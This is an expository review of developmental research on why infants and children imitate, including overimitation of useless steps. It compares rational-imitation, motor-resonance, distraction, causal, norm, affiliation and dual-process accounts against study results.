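A learner can also consider what the action changes. Suppose an adult picks up three pegs, moves them around a board and puts them back where they were. The learner cannot take a new arrangement of the pegs as the goal, so the movements themselves become a likelier one. A similar inference may explain why infants copied the hopping of a toy mouse when there was no house for it to reach. Yasuda, Li and colleagues (2025), in *15‐Month‐Olds' Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts*, list cues that may lead people to see an action on an object as social, including identical start and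 end states, causal opacity and the absence of any outside reason for handling the object.

Seeing people act in unison may be another cue to copy faithfully. Rizvanović and colleagues report that three- to six-year-olds copied more faithfully after seeing two adults perform the same actions side by side at the same time than after seeing one adult perform them twice or two adults perform them one after the other. An odd method is less likely to be a personal quirk when two people use it together, since they probably learned it from a common source.

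Rizvanović and colleagues asked whether cooperation has a similar effect. They showed 101 children aged three to six how to get a sticker out of a wooden box. Partway through, someone touched the top of the box with a T-shaped stick, which did nothing. The children saw either one adult or two adults working together, and either one hand or two on the stick. When two adults held the stick, each used one hand.

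Of the children who had watched one adult, 58 percent copied the use of the stick, compared with 49 percent of those who had watched two. The difference was not significant and was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The number of hands on the stick made little difference, with 54 percent of children copying when there was one hand and 53 percent when there were two.

The two adults cooperated but didn't act in unison. They mostly took turns, avoided looking at each other and were visibly trying to get something out of a box, all of which may have led children to see their actions as instrumental. Children who had watched two adults also operated the box with one of them, who waited for the child to pick up the stick before helping with it. A child might have taken her waiting for doubt. The experiment shows that a second adult isn't enough to increase copying, but the number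 of people could still matter.

### Copying to be like the demonstrator

Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter propose that imitation helps children build relationships as well as learn skills. A child who wants to get on with an adult, or to be part of the adult's group, can show this by copying the adult. The child may know that tapping a box is unnecessary and separate from opening it, but copy the tapping anyway for the sake of the relationship.

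In 2009, Over and Carpenter found that children imitated more after being primed with the idea of other people being left out of a group. The study used a single combined score, so it doesn't show that children copied more useless steps in particular.

The effect of exclusion may also change with age. *I wanna be like you* (Dragon and Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes a 2016 experiment in which five- and six-year-olds copied more accurately after members of their own group had rejected them. In a 2025 study, younger preschoolers showed the same pattern, but older ones overimitated more after a game of catch in which the other players included them. If exclusion makes children anxious to belong, it isn't clear why the older preschoolers did the opposite.

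Nielsen and Blank (2011) had children aged four and five watch one adult open a box efficiently and another open it with unnecessary steps, then varied who was in the room when the children took their turn. The children were more likely to include the extra steps if the adult who had demonstrated them was present, and tended to use the efficient method when alone. They had seen the box open without the extra steps, so they had little reason to think those steps were necessary.

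The children's behavior fits the affiliation account, but they might have thought that each adult had her own rules for the box and followed the rules of whoever was there. Children can also copy an adult who is absent. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator left the room and children still copied her, though they had seen only one way to open the box.

Whom children copy may depend on how many methods they have seen. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that children copied helpful and antisocial demonstrators equally, and preferred the helpful one only once they knew of more than one solution. If children copied useless steps mainly to be liked, they should have preferred the helpful demonstrator from the start. The finding suggests that social preferences help children choose between methods they know, and have less influence on whether they copy the only method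 they have seen.

Whiten and colleagues likewise doubt that social theories explain their results at Edinburgh Zoo, where visitors copied a stranger who had already walked away. The norm account explains this copying better than other social theories do, if visitors thought the extra steps were part of the game.

Some studies found that autistic children, who often find social interaction difficult, copied fewer useless steps than other children. This would fit the affiliation account, but Dragon and Poulin-Dubois cite several others that found similar rates in both groups. They note that the social abilities of autistic children vary widely, which may explain the disagreement.

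### What infants expect of people who act alike

Copying can help a child belong only if other people notice it and treat it as a sign of a relationship. Even infants seem to do this, and they take into account whether two people had another reason to act alike.

In a 2018 study by Liberman, Kinzler and Woodward, 16-month-olds expected two people who had both lit a lamp with their heads to be friendly with each other. They did not expect this when both people's arms were wrapped in a blanket, which was enough to explain why both had used their heads.

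Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, tested the same idea by showing animated shapes to two groups of sixteen 15-month-olds. One character reached a star by a winding path through a maze that had no shorter route. Another took an equally winding path across an empty area. A third character followed each of them in turn for half of the infants, and only watched for the other half. All the infants then saw the third character approach one of the other two, and the researchers measured how long the infants looked.

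| What the third character had done | Looking time when it approached the efficient character | Looking time when it approached the inefficient character |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both | 21.4 seconds | 14.0 seconds |
| Only watched | 10.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

These looking times suggest that infants expected a character that only watched to prefer the efficient character, and a follower to prefer the inefficient one. The follower had copied both characters equally often. But it had no other way to go in the maze, while in the empty area its only visible reason for taking a long detour was that the other character had taken it.

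Bas and Mascaro argue that copying a wasteful action is a good social signal partly because it takes extra effort and is unlikely to happen by chance. Two people who take the shortest path to a bus stop may never have met, but if they both circle the same tree three times on the way, one has probably copied the other or they learned it together. The experiment doesn't show what kind of relationship infants infer. They might think the follower likes the inefficient character, trusts it or sees it as a leader.

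Yasuda and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their 15-month-olds expected a shape to approach another shape whose movement it had imitated. They did not expect this when the same movement took the imitator around an obstacle to an object that changed color on contact. Infants may have decided that the object explained the movement. The researchers also take seriously the possibility that infants cannot see imitation as social when an object is involved. Bas and Mascaro's results count against this second explanation, since their characters were collecting stars and infants still drew a social conclusion from the unnecessary detour.

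Dragon and Poulin-Dubois tested whether infants who prefer their own group also overimitate more. They showed infants aged 16 to 21 months (average about 18) how to open three boxes. Each demonstration included a useless step, such as tapping the lid, between two necessary ones. The infants performed 89 percent of the necessary actions but only 16 percent of the useless ones. The researchers measured group preference with videos in which a woman and a humanoid robot each offered the infant a toy.

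Infants who preferred the woman's toy did not overimitate more than the others. But the infants as a whole chose her toy only 51 percent of the time, so the task may not have measured group preference. Most had never seen a robot and may have been curious about it. The infants also overimitated so little that a link would have been hard to detect. Even a reliable preference for humans over robots would be only indirectly relevant to the affiliation account, which concerns a child's wish to be like a particular demonstrator or group. The experiment does not support the idea that a general wish to belong produces overimitation at this age, but it is only weak evidence against it.

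### Overimitation in different cultures

Most of the experiments described so far tested children in Europe or North America. If overimitation depends on learning norms, children in different communities might copy to different degrees, since communities differ in how adults teach and how strictly they expect children to follow a set method.

Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) found overimitation among Bushman children in the Kalahari, which made it less likely that overimitation was a product of Western schooling or parenting. Children who had already discovered an efficient way to get a reward switched to a longer method with useless steps after seeing an adult use it. This suggests that they weren't copying for lack of a solution.

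Berl and Hewlett (2015), however, studied the Aka, a foraging people of the Congo Basin, and found that children copied useless steps less than adults did. Aka children also copied them less than children of the neighboring Ngandu, a farming people. Many of the Aka children who got the reward did so without the useless steps.

The two studies count against the claim that all children overimitate, but not against the weaker claim that people everywhere can overimitate. The Aka adults copied useless steps, so the tendency may develop later in some communities than in others. Later cross-cultural comparisons have mostly found small differences. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois cite several such studies, including one in which the demonstrator's presence affected overimitation across cultural groups.

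*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) reports that, across cultures, boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls did. Neither the norm account nor the affiliation account obviously predicts this difference.

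## Whether selective copying in infants shows reasoning about goals

Infants copied the head touch more often when the demonstrator's hands were free than when she was holding a blanket around herself. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants consider why she used her head. Holding the blanket gave her a reason to do so, but it also took her hands off the table and covered most of her upper body. Two groups of researchers have each argued that one of these side effects explains the result, even if infants don't think about her reasons.

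### Hands on the table

In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues pointed out that infants always put their hands on the table beside the lamp when they copy the head touch, to keep steady as they lean forward. The demonstrator also had her hands on the table when they were free, but not when she was holding the blanket. Infants may simply have copied the action that looked more like one they could perform.

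The proposed mechanism is motor resonance, activity in the brain's motor system while someone watches another person act. Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, cites evidence that this activity is stronger when the watcher can perform the action. On this account, seeing the demonstrator bend down with her hands on the table activates the infant's own way of bending down. If the lamp then lights up, the infant associates that movement with the lamp and tends to repeat it later. Infants can't do a head touch without putting their hands on the table, so seeing one done that way activates the movement less.

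Paulus and colleagues repeated the two original conditions and added three more to separate the effect of the demonstrator's posture from that of her reasons. In one, she held her hands in the air as she touched the lamp with her forehead. In another, she rested her hands on two balls on the table. In the third, a large red button fastened the blanket around her shoulders, and her hands hung free underneath.

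If infants copy a demonstrator's use of her head only when nothing explains it, they should copy her when her hands are in the air or hanging under a blanket, since she could have used them. They should use their own hands when hers are busy with balls. Instead, the infants often copied the demonstrator whose hands were busy and seldom copied the other two.

Paulus and colleagues later mounted the lamp where infants could lean forward to it without putting their hands on the table. According to Heimann and colleagues, the difference between the hands-free and hands-occupied conditions then disappeared. The blanket still gave the demonstrator a reason to use their head, so infants reasoning about efficiency should still have copied selectively. This result is probably the best evidence for the posture explanation.

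*Motor System Activation Predicts Goal Imitation in 7-Month-Old Infants* (Filippi, Cannon and colleagues, 2016) also links infants' copying to their motor systems. The researchers used scalp electrodes to measure infants' brain activity as the infants watched an experimenter act. Motor system activity during watching predicted whether infants then imitated the experimenter's goal. Because this finding is about copying goals, it doesn't favor motor resonance over goal inference. The motor system might be part of how infants work out goals.

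### An eye-catching blanket

The odd sight of a woman with her whole upper body wrapped in a blanket may distract an infant from what she does with her head. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) call this perceptual distraction and test it with 58 infants, using the two original conditions and two new ones.

In the familiarization condition, the demonstrator wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and held it throughout. She played with the infant by kicking a ball, and later with the parent's help. The infant was used to the blanket by the time she lit the lamp. In the distraction condition, her hands were free, but she placed two black boxes with red smiley faces beside her, one on each side.

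| Condition | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71 percent) |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 (29 percent) |
| Hands holding the blanket, after familiarization | 11 of 15 (73 percent) |
| Hands free, with smiley faces | 8 of 15 (53 percent) |

The familiarization result is a problem for the rational imitation account. Those infants had several extra minutes to learn that the demonstrator couldn't use her hands, so they had at least as good an explanation for the head touch as the infants in the original blanket condition. The result is also a problem for the motor resonance account, because her hands were not on the table.

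The effect of the smiley faces is less certain. Infants copied less often with the faces than in the hands-free condition, but the rate did not differ significantly from the rate in either the hands-free or the blanket condition. Beisert and colleagues did find a significant trend when they ranked the three conditions as hands free, smiley faces and blanket. But the hands-free and blanket conditions already differed significantly, so the trend adds little evidence that the smiley faces distracted the infants.

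Beisert and colleagues conclude that their findings rule out rational imitation. That seems too strong for a result that depends mainly on 15 infants. A defender of rational imitation could also suggest that the infants thought the game was to do things without hands, because they had spent minutes playing with a woman who kicked the ball and never used her hands. Beisert and colleagues did not test this.

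They also use distraction to explain Paulus and colleagues' results. They argue that raised hands and a big button are strange enough to distract an infant, whereas the balls stop being distracting once the demonstrator stops playing with them. This explanation fits the results, but almost any unusual sight can be called a distraction once the results are known. Measuring separately what infants look at would help.

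In Király and colleagues' first experiment, infants who copied the head touch had watched the demonstrator for an average of 34.4 seconds, and infants who didn't copy had watched for 34.1 seconds. So the infants who didn't copy hadn't looked away from her, but total looking time can't rule out that they were looking at the blanket instead of her head.

### Replies from defenders of goal reasoning

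In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue that the button condition doesn't show what Paulus and colleagues say it does. The demonstrator showed that her hands were free, for example by moving her chair, but she did this before the head touch, and infants may not have connected the two. During the head touch, her hands were out of sight, much as they were when she was holding the blanket. Fourteen-month-olds also may not know that a button can hold up a blanket.

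They make the same objection to another condition in which the blanket was buttoned. The demonstrator pressed the lamp with her hand, which did nothing, and then lit it with her head. Few infants copied the head touch, although it was the only method they had seen work. Buttelmann and Zmyj point out that the lamp was off when infants received it, so those who tried a hand first may have decided that it was broken. They add that rational imitation makes no clear prediction here, because the infant and the demonstrator face the same constraint. This second point is less convincing, because an efficient learner should use the head if a hand doesn't work and a head does.

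They don't address the raised hands, the balls or the repositioned lamp in their commentary. A defender of the reasoning account might say that a woman with a ball under each hand can easily let go, so the balls don't explain why she used her head. She could let go of a blanket too, but a cold person has a reason to hold on to it. It is harder to explain why infants seldom copied her when her hands were plainly visible in the air.

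Motor resonance does not easily explain some other experiments. Heimann and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Zmyj and colleagues in which 12-month-olds copied selectively when the demonstrator's hands were tied to the table but not when a blanket covered them. The tied hands were on the table, roughly where an infant would put its own, so under motor resonance their position should have encouraged copying. Schwier and colleagues found selective copying at the same age in a task that used a toy animal and a barrier, with no blanket or head touch. Perceptual distraction could still explain these results if the ropes and barriers attracted the infants' attention.

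The dependence on ostensive cues is a problem for both simpler explanations. Király and colleagues found that the blanket made a difference only when the demonstrator addressed the infant, although she wore the same blanket and held her hands the same way when she ignored the infant. They also argue that automatic copying of a movement should be more exact, but few of the infants who copied used their foreheads.

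These arguments are not decisive, because the groups were small and the ignored infants watched from farther away, where the position of the demonstrator's hands and the look of the blanket may have been less noticeable.

### How often the effect appears

Several laboratories have replicated the original difference, but Heimann and colleagues did not. They tested 30 children averaging 16.6 months old in a laboratory, and 33 averaging 13.3 months old at home or at day care. The children waited about 28 minutes between the demonstration and their turn in the laboratory, and about 10 minutes elsewhere.

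The children did copy from memory. Overall, 29 of the 63 used their heads, compared with two of 41 who had seen no demonstration. But they copied equally often whether the demonstrator's hands were visible or covered. The table compares these results with others from the same basic test.

| Experiment | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
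| Király and colleagues, infant addressed | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Heimann and colleagues, laboratory | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Heimann and colleagues, home or day care | 7 of 16 | 7 of 17 |

Although the groups in each experiment are small, the two Swedish experiments included 63 children in total and would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the 48 percentage points in the original study. They could easily have missed a gap of 20 points, because the margin of error on the combined difference is about 25 points either way.

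Heimann and colleagues suggest the discrepancy may have arisen because their demonstrator didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the children had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket. But the demonstrators in Paulus's experiments didn't pretend to be cold either, and infants still copied less when the demonstrator held the blanket. Zmyj and colleagues also found selective copying without verbal cues.

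Age may matter more, because the studies that found the effect tested infants up to 15 months old, and most of the children in Heimann's laboratory group were older than that. The children tested at home or at day care were within that age range, but they had already played with the lamp for about 47 seconds before the demonstration. This gave them a chance to discover that they could light it by hand, so they may have had less to learn from watching.

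The experiment outside the laboratory also provides a test of whether distraction affects copying. In about half of the cases with visible hands, the demonstrator had the blanket wrapped around her body. This made no detectable difference to copying, but each group had only about eight children.

### Infants who switch with the demonstrator

In most of these experiments, each infant saw only one condition. Because there were so few infants, the group that saw a model with free hands could by chance have included more infants who tend to copy. Gellén and Buttelmann (2017) reduced this risk in *Fourteen-Month-Olds Adapt Their Imitative Behavior in Light of a Model's Constraints* by showing 82 infants both conditions.

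Each infant saw a demonstrator perform two odd actions. She operated one box by pressing it with her forehead, with her hands either free or holding a blanket, and another by sitting on it, with her hands either free or holding a cardboard box. Each infant saw one action with free hands and the other with occupied hands, and had two turns at each. One box lit up and the other played a melody.

Seventy infants provided usable data in both conditions. They copied within 20 seconds in about 19 percent of turns when the demonstrator's hands had been free and about 8 percent when they had been occupied, a significant difference. It came almost entirely from the 40 infants who began with the light, who copied in 22.5 percent of turns in the hands-free condition and 5 percent in the hands-occupied condition. The 30 who began with the melody copied about equally in both conditions, at 13 and 12 percent.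 Gellén and Buttelmann suggest that infants couldn't see where the sound came from and were more interested in exploring the box by hand.

An infant who switches could be responding to the demonstrator's reasons, her posture or her strange appearance, since all three changed between conditions. Gellén and Buttelmann therefore also compared each infant's first and second turns. If infants copy because they think using the head must be more efficient, they should copy less on the second turn, after finding that a hand works. If they copy to find out why she chose the odd method, they might copy more when she chooses it again. If the blanket distracts them, they should copy more the second time they see it. If they copy through motor resonance, the amount of copying should not change.

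Gellén and Buttelmann report increases in several of these comparisons and describe the results as mixed, but their percentages represent very few infants. Among infants who began with free hands, seven of 37 copied within 20 seconds on the first turn and eight of 30 on the second. Among those who began with occupied hands, one of 38 did so on the first turn and two of 35 on the second. These changes are too small to distinguish between the explanations.

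### Comparing the predictions

In the table, "high" and "low" refer to how often infants should copy the odd action. In the last two rows, "gap" means they should copy more when the demonstrator's hands are free than when they are occupied.

| Demonstration | Reasoning about efficiency | Motor resonance | Perceptual distraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free on the table | high | high | high | usually high |
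| Hands holding a blanket | low | low | low | usually low |
| Hands up in the air | high | low | low | low |
| Hands on balls on the table | low | high | high | high |
| Blanket buttoned, hands free underneath | high | low | low | low |
| Hands holding a blanket the infant is used to | low | low | high | high |
| Hands free, smiley faces nearby | high | high | low | in between |
| Hands tied to the table | low | high | low | low |
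| Lamp within reach without bracing | gap | no gap | gap | no gap |
| Demonstrator ignores the infant | gap | gap | gap | no gap |

Perceptual distraction matches the most rows, but several of those matches depend on deciding afterwards what counts as distracting. Reasoning about efficiency matches the fewest. Adding natural pedagogy gives the right prediction for the last row, but it doesn't help with the raised hands or the familiar blanket.

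More than one of these explanations may be right. An infant who is staring at the blanket may not notice the head touch well enough to wonder about it, and an infant who can't bend down without support may not try the movement even if they understand it. According to Heimann and colleagues, researchers who later tried to combine rational action with motor resonance found some support for both and concluded that a full theory must also include ostensive and other social cues.

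### Whether infants have the abilities that reasoning requires

Paulus also argues that rational imitation is implausible because it requires abilities that one-year-olds lack. An infant who reasons as Gergely and colleagues propose must know what the demonstrator can do, relate her body parts to its own, and think about what she could have done instead.

He cites experiments suggesting that each ability develops later. Two-and-a-half-year-olds had trouble choosing whom to ask for help when only one of two people could help, such as a tall person who could reach a high cupboard. After watching someone put a sticker on another person's body, 20-month-olds put a sticker on the same part of their own body only about 20 percent of the time. Children aged three and four watched a ball roll down a forked tube and come out of one exit, then answered whether it could have gone anywhere else. They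 were right 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

All of these tasks also require children to follow instructions or answer questions, so failing them doesn't show that younger children lack simpler forms of the abilities. An infant may only need to expect people to press things with their hands and notice when someone with free hands doesn't, rather than think about what the demonstrator could have done. The research on animated balls suggests that infants have such expectations by their first birthday. The sticker task does fit the finding that infants copy the head touch only roughly.

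Paulus also objects that the principle of rational action names an ability without explaining how it works. That was fair when the principle had only been stated verbally. Inverse planning models now describe a procedure that would produce the judgments the principle attributes to infants, but nobody has shown that infants follow it.

### What a better test would need

Selective copying is hard to interpret, mainly because the demonstrator's reasons, posture and appearance usually change together. An experiment could vary them separately, for example by keeping her hands on the table in every condition and tying them down in only some. Eye tracking could show whether infants look at her head or at the blanket around her when she touches the lamp. Infants could also see both ordinary and strange-looking reasons for not using the hands, after equal time to get used to each.

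Laboratories would have to agree beforehand on the infants' age, the delay, whether the demonstrator says she is cold, and how long infants have to respond. They would also have to agree on what counts as copying, since the usual rule includes near misses. If the true rates were 55 percent with free hands and 35 percent with occupied hands, an experiment would need about 96 infants in each of those conditions, compared with 13 and 14 in the original groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

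## Whether children believe the extra steps are needed

Touching a lamp with the forehead lights it, but tapping the lid of a puzzle box does nothing, so a child who copies the tap either thinks it does something or has another reason to copy it. On the causal account, children think the step is needed. On the norm account, they think it is the proper way to do the task. On the affiliation account, they want to be like the adult or to be liked by her. The table lists each account's predictions for what happens when an experimenter changes the situation.

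| Change | The child thinks the step is needed | The child thinks the step is proper | The child wants to be like the adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objects are simple and familiar | Copies less | Copies as before | Copies as before |
| The adult leaves | Copies as before | Copies as before, or slightly less | Copies less |
| Someone gets the reward without the step | Stops | Stops if the short way seems proper too | Follows whichever adult matters more |
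| An experimenter asks about the step | Calls it necessary | Calls it correct | Calls it unnecessary |

The "copy all, refine later" account is harder to classify, because a child who copies by default need not have any view on whether the extra steps are needed. Such a child should copy an unfamiliar procedure at first, drop the extra steps after learning that they make no difference, and have little to say when asked about them.

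### Familiar objects

Most puzzle boxes are strange enough that a child could reasonably wonder what a bolt is for, even if the box is transparent. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) removed most of this doubt by using simple objects with no mechanism. They tested 94 children aged five to eight on five tasks. In each task, an adult made one pointless hand movement, such as stroking the top of a box before taking out a toy lion, or turning a block all the way round before adding it to a tower. An experimenter then asked the child to get the lion out or build the tower as quickly as possible.

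The 42 children who had watched the adult in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five pointless movements, and the 52 who had watched her on video copied 1.2. If mistaken beliefs about causes were the only reason for overimitation, they should have copied almost none.

The children then rated clips of the actions on a five-point scale from sensible (a smartly dressed man) to silly (a clown). On average, they rated the pointless movements 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than the useful ones, depending on the task. Children who had copied a movement rated it sillier than children who hadn't, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). Perhaps children who noticed a movement were more likely both to copy it and to find it silly, or perhaps performing it made it obvious that it was pointless. Either way, the ratings are hard to explain if the copiers thought the movements were needed.

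Asking children before they act gives a less definite answer. Marsh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kenward, Karlsson and Persson, who asked five-year-olds whether they would perform a useless step and why. Only 10 percent said the step was needed, and the other 90 percent couldn't give a reason. One would expect these answers if children copy by default, but the researchers counted only children who went on to perform the step.

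The advantage of the live demonstration fits the affiliation account, because a child cannot get to know a person on a screen. Infants also learn less from video for other reasons, but Marsh and colleagues note that this difference reportedly fades by about age three.

They also had the demonstrator look up at the child for about a second, just before either the pointless movement or a useful one. Under natural pedagogy, children should copy a movement more when it follows eye contact. The younger children showed no such effect, and the older ones copied the pointless movement less when she looked at them first. The researchers had predicted the opposite result. They suggest, as one possibility, that the glance made the older children think about the movement and see that it was pointless.

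### After someone shows the short way

A child who has seen someone get the reward without the extra steps has direct evidence that those steps aren't needed. In *The role of social interaction and pedagogical cues for eliciting and reducing overimitation in preschoolers* (2014), Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues first showed five-year-olds how to get the reward with the extra steps. The children copied these steps whether the demonstrator spoke to them as a teacher would or didn't communicate with them. A second adult then got the reward without the extra steps. Children dropped the steps if this adult was communicative but kept them if she was not.

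The second adult got the reward in the same way in both cases, so a child thinking only about the mechanism should have learned the same thing. Perhaps the children paid less attention to an adult who ignored them. They may also have thought that the communicative adult was teaching them an acceptable way to do the task, which would fit the norm account. The affiliation account does not easily explain the first part of the experiment, because children have little reason to want to be like an adult who ignores them.

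The order of the demonstrations may also matter. In *Contrasting Social and Cognitive Accounts on Overimitation* (2018), Schleihauf, Graetz and colleagues reported three experiments with 100 children. In the first, five-year-olds could see the reward throughout, including that the useless steps had no effect on it. They copied these steps after a demonstration that included them, and still did so after a second demonstration that left them out. The second experiment reversed the order, and children who had already learned the shorter method did not adopt the longer one.

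The causal account explains the second result, because these children already knew a method that worked without the extra steps. It doesn't explain the first, in which children kept performing steps that they had seen were unnecessary. If children wanted to be like the latest demonstrator, they would have switched methods in both cases. The results fit better with the idea that children copy a whole procedure when they don't yet have one of their own, and are then slow to change it.

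Other experiments found that children copy useless steps even after learning an efficient method. In *Optimizing imitation* (2021), Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues showed preschoolers a video of an efficient two-step way to open a box. The children copied it, then watched a four-step version with useless steps and copied that too. Children in the Kalahari also took up a longer method after finding an efficient one themselves. Speidel and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which five- and six-year-olds saw an inefficient demonstration, an efficient one and then the inefficient one again. The children switched methods each time, whether the demonstrator was a person or a robot.

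Children who return to the long way after getting the reward by the short way almost certainly do not think the long way is necessary. They may have taken their next turn as a request to do what they had just seen. In Speidel's videos, the demonstrator ended by pointing at the camera and saying "Your turn!"

### After the adult has gone

The affiliation account predicts less copying once the adult has gone, as Nielsen and Blank found, but most visitors at Edinburgh Zoo still copied the stranger after she had left. Of the 84 who removed the useless bolt after watching her, 78 used her technique, either pushing it from behind or dragging it from the front. These 78 copied the form of her action as well as its effect on the box.

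Whiten and colleagues conclude that the visitors assumed her actions were a good guide to what would work. They argue that people usually come to see an action as a norm because many others do it, or because someone presents it as the thing to do. The visitors saw one person open the box once, and she didn't address them. The visitors may still have thought the steps were part of a game. Automatic causal encoding doesn't fit the results well either, since 16 of the 100 visitors left out every useless step.

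### Why copying increases with age

Children tend to copy extra steps more as they get older. If they copied because they misunderstood how things work, they should do it less as they learn about lids, locks and levers. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois found that 16- to 21-month-olds performed only 16 percent of the useless actions, and two-year-olds also tend to leave them out. In a 2007 experiment by McGuigan and colleagues, five-year-olds who had watched a video overimitated, while three-year-olds were more likely to perform only the useful actions. The children in Marsh's experiment copied more as they got older, and a 2011 laboratory comparison found more copying in adults than in children.

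At the zoo, children aged four to nine, children aged 10 to 15 and adults copied about equally. This might mean that the increase levels off in childhood. The task might also have been too easy to show a difference, since the typical visitor in each group who watched the demonstration copied every useless step.

Part of the increase in copying before school age probably comes from better memory and control of action. In a study by Speidel and colleagues, the first steps of a four-step sequence released a puzzle box when it was locked but did nothing when it was unlocked. Older preschoolers copied more of the sequence than younger ones in both cases, so the increase was not specific to useless steps.

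Memory also affects which steps children leave out. In a 2011 experiment by Simpson and Riggs, children who had to wait before their turn forgot more actions, and were more likely to omit the useless one than the one that mattered most. In a 2014 experiment by Subiaul and Schilder, three- and four-year-olds learned to touch pictures on a screen in order from a demonstrator who needlessly tapped one picture twice. The children copied the double tap more when they had two pictures to remember than when they had three.

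Memory is less likely to explain the increase in copying between ages five and eight in Marsh's experiment, where the tasks had only three actions. Older children copied more than younger ones after a live demonstration but not after a video. Marsh and colleagues suggest that children become more sensitive to social cues as they make friends at school, but parents' ratings of their children's social abilities did not predict copying.

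Keupp and colleagues argue that overimitation results from children's growing understanding of both causes and social rules. An older child may be better at recognizing that tapping a box doesn't open it, and so more likely to think the tapping must be done for another reason.

Marsh and her colleagues propose that beliefs about causes matter most before about age five and social motives matter more afterwards, but the evidence only partly fits this pattern. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'* (2018) describes an experiment in which children aged four to seven saw one person use an inefficient method and another use a more efficient one, on either an opaque or a transparent box. In one condition, the children learned that the first person had been taught how to use the box. Only the six- and seven-year-olds copied more when the box was opaque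 and when they knew that this person had been taught, so the older children were considering causes as well as social information.

### Copying first and thinking later

The thesis *Why do we imitate nonsense?* concludes from three studies that neither mistaken beliefs nor social motives alone can explain overimitation. Hanna Schleihauf and Stefanie Hoehl instead propose a dual-process account, in which children copy in two ways. The first is quick and takes little effort. When an adult does something that looks like operating a device, such as pressing a button, children copy it without asking what it is for. The second is deliberate. If an action plainly has no effect on the device, or if children learn of a shorter way, they consider whether there is another reason to perform the action. Only then should it matter whether they like the demonstrator or think they are following a rule.

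*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* tested this with five-year-olds in Germany. The children sat drawing with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the woman whose picture was torn and gave her a new one. Then either the adult who had torn the picture or the one who had helped performed four useless steps, two on a transparent box and two elsewhere, before taking a marble from the box with a magnetic rod. The children took their turn alone. Next, the other of these two adults got a marble using only the rod, and the children had a second turn. A separate group of 28 children tried the box without seeing a demonstration.

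| Useless step | No demonstration (28 children) | After the long way (61 children) | After the short way (61 children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed a lever on the box | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| Pressed a button on the box | 11% | 74% | 48% |
| Tapped the rod on the palm | 0% | 38% | 15% |
| Clapped | 0% | 16% | 11% |

These figures combine the children who saw the helpful adult first with those who saw the unhelpful adult first. Children mostly copied the steps on the box, as both the dual-process account and the causal account predict. The causal account predicts this because a button is more likely than clapping to release a marble. The finding also fits the earlier result that children copied a useless action less when a gap separated it from the prize. Neither of the social accounts obviously explains why contact with the box should matter.

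The results gave less support to the second process. The researchers expected the adults' behavior to matter only after children had seen the short way. Copying did fall after the short way, but by a similar amount whether the helpful or the unhelpful adult had shown the useless steps. Children who had learned these steps from the helpful adult still performed more of them than the group without a demonstration did (p = 0.006), while those who had learned them from the unhelpful adult did not differ significantly from that group (p = 0.075). The difference between the helpful and unhelpful adults' groups was also not significant. The helpful adult's advantage was larger on the first turn (2.1 steps against 1.6) than on the second (1.2 against 1.0), the reverse of what the account predicts.

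The experiment therefore supports the idea that children copy readily at first, even from someone unpleasant, more strongly than the idea that they later choose according to whom they like. Schleihauf and Hoehl also did not check how the children felt about the two adults. For both reasons, the earlier conclusion that social preferences guide children once they know two methods is uncertain.

### When the movement is the goal

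The three main accounts mostly treat the useless step as an addition to a goal, such as getting a toy. In *The role of context in "overimitation"*, March, Rigby Dames and colleagues propose that children sometimes take the movement itself to be a goal. People watching a dancer, for example, don't assume she is trying to get somewhere. The paper draws on a 2013 study in which adults tended to think a cartoon character was moving for the sake of moving if its route to a box was clearly wasteful. Inverse planning describes this kind of inference, because an odd movement makes more sense if the demonstrator wants to make it. A child who then reproduces the movement is emulating a goal and copying an action at the same time.

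In their first experiment, an adult showed 30 children aged two to five some unusual movements. She hopped coins across a table, for instance, and either put them in a box or left them at an unmarked spot. She also made gestures, such as crossing her arms and either rubbing her shoulders or making the same movement without touching them. Each condition had two tasks with objects and two with gestures, and the researchers scored each pair of tasks out of two. Children scored an average of 1.53 for copying how she moved when the movement had no visible result and 0.87 when it had one.

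The second experiment, with 58 children, was more like an overimitation task, because both coin demonstrations ended with the coins in the box. On the way, the adult hopped them either to plates of matching colors or to blank spots. Children copied the hopping less when the plates gave it an apparent purpose. On the same scale, averaged over both kinds of task, they scored 0.93 when the movement had an apparent purpose and 1.42 when it did not.

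Children might copy the hopping less when there are plates simply because the plates distract them. To test this, March and colleagues ran a third experiment with 36 children, using the same objects in both conditions and hopping the coins either straight to the box or to an unmarked place first. Children still copied the manner more when it was the less efficient way to the box, but the difference was smaller (1.52 against 1.18) and only just significant, so distraction may explain some of the difference in the first two experiments.

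The experimenter scored the children as they played and knew which version they had seen. In the third experiment, a second observer agreed with every score she checked. The adult introduced most of the tasks with an invented word such as "wubsing," which may have suggested that the manner was important. In the second experiment, however, children copied the manner about as much when the adult instead described the task by its result.

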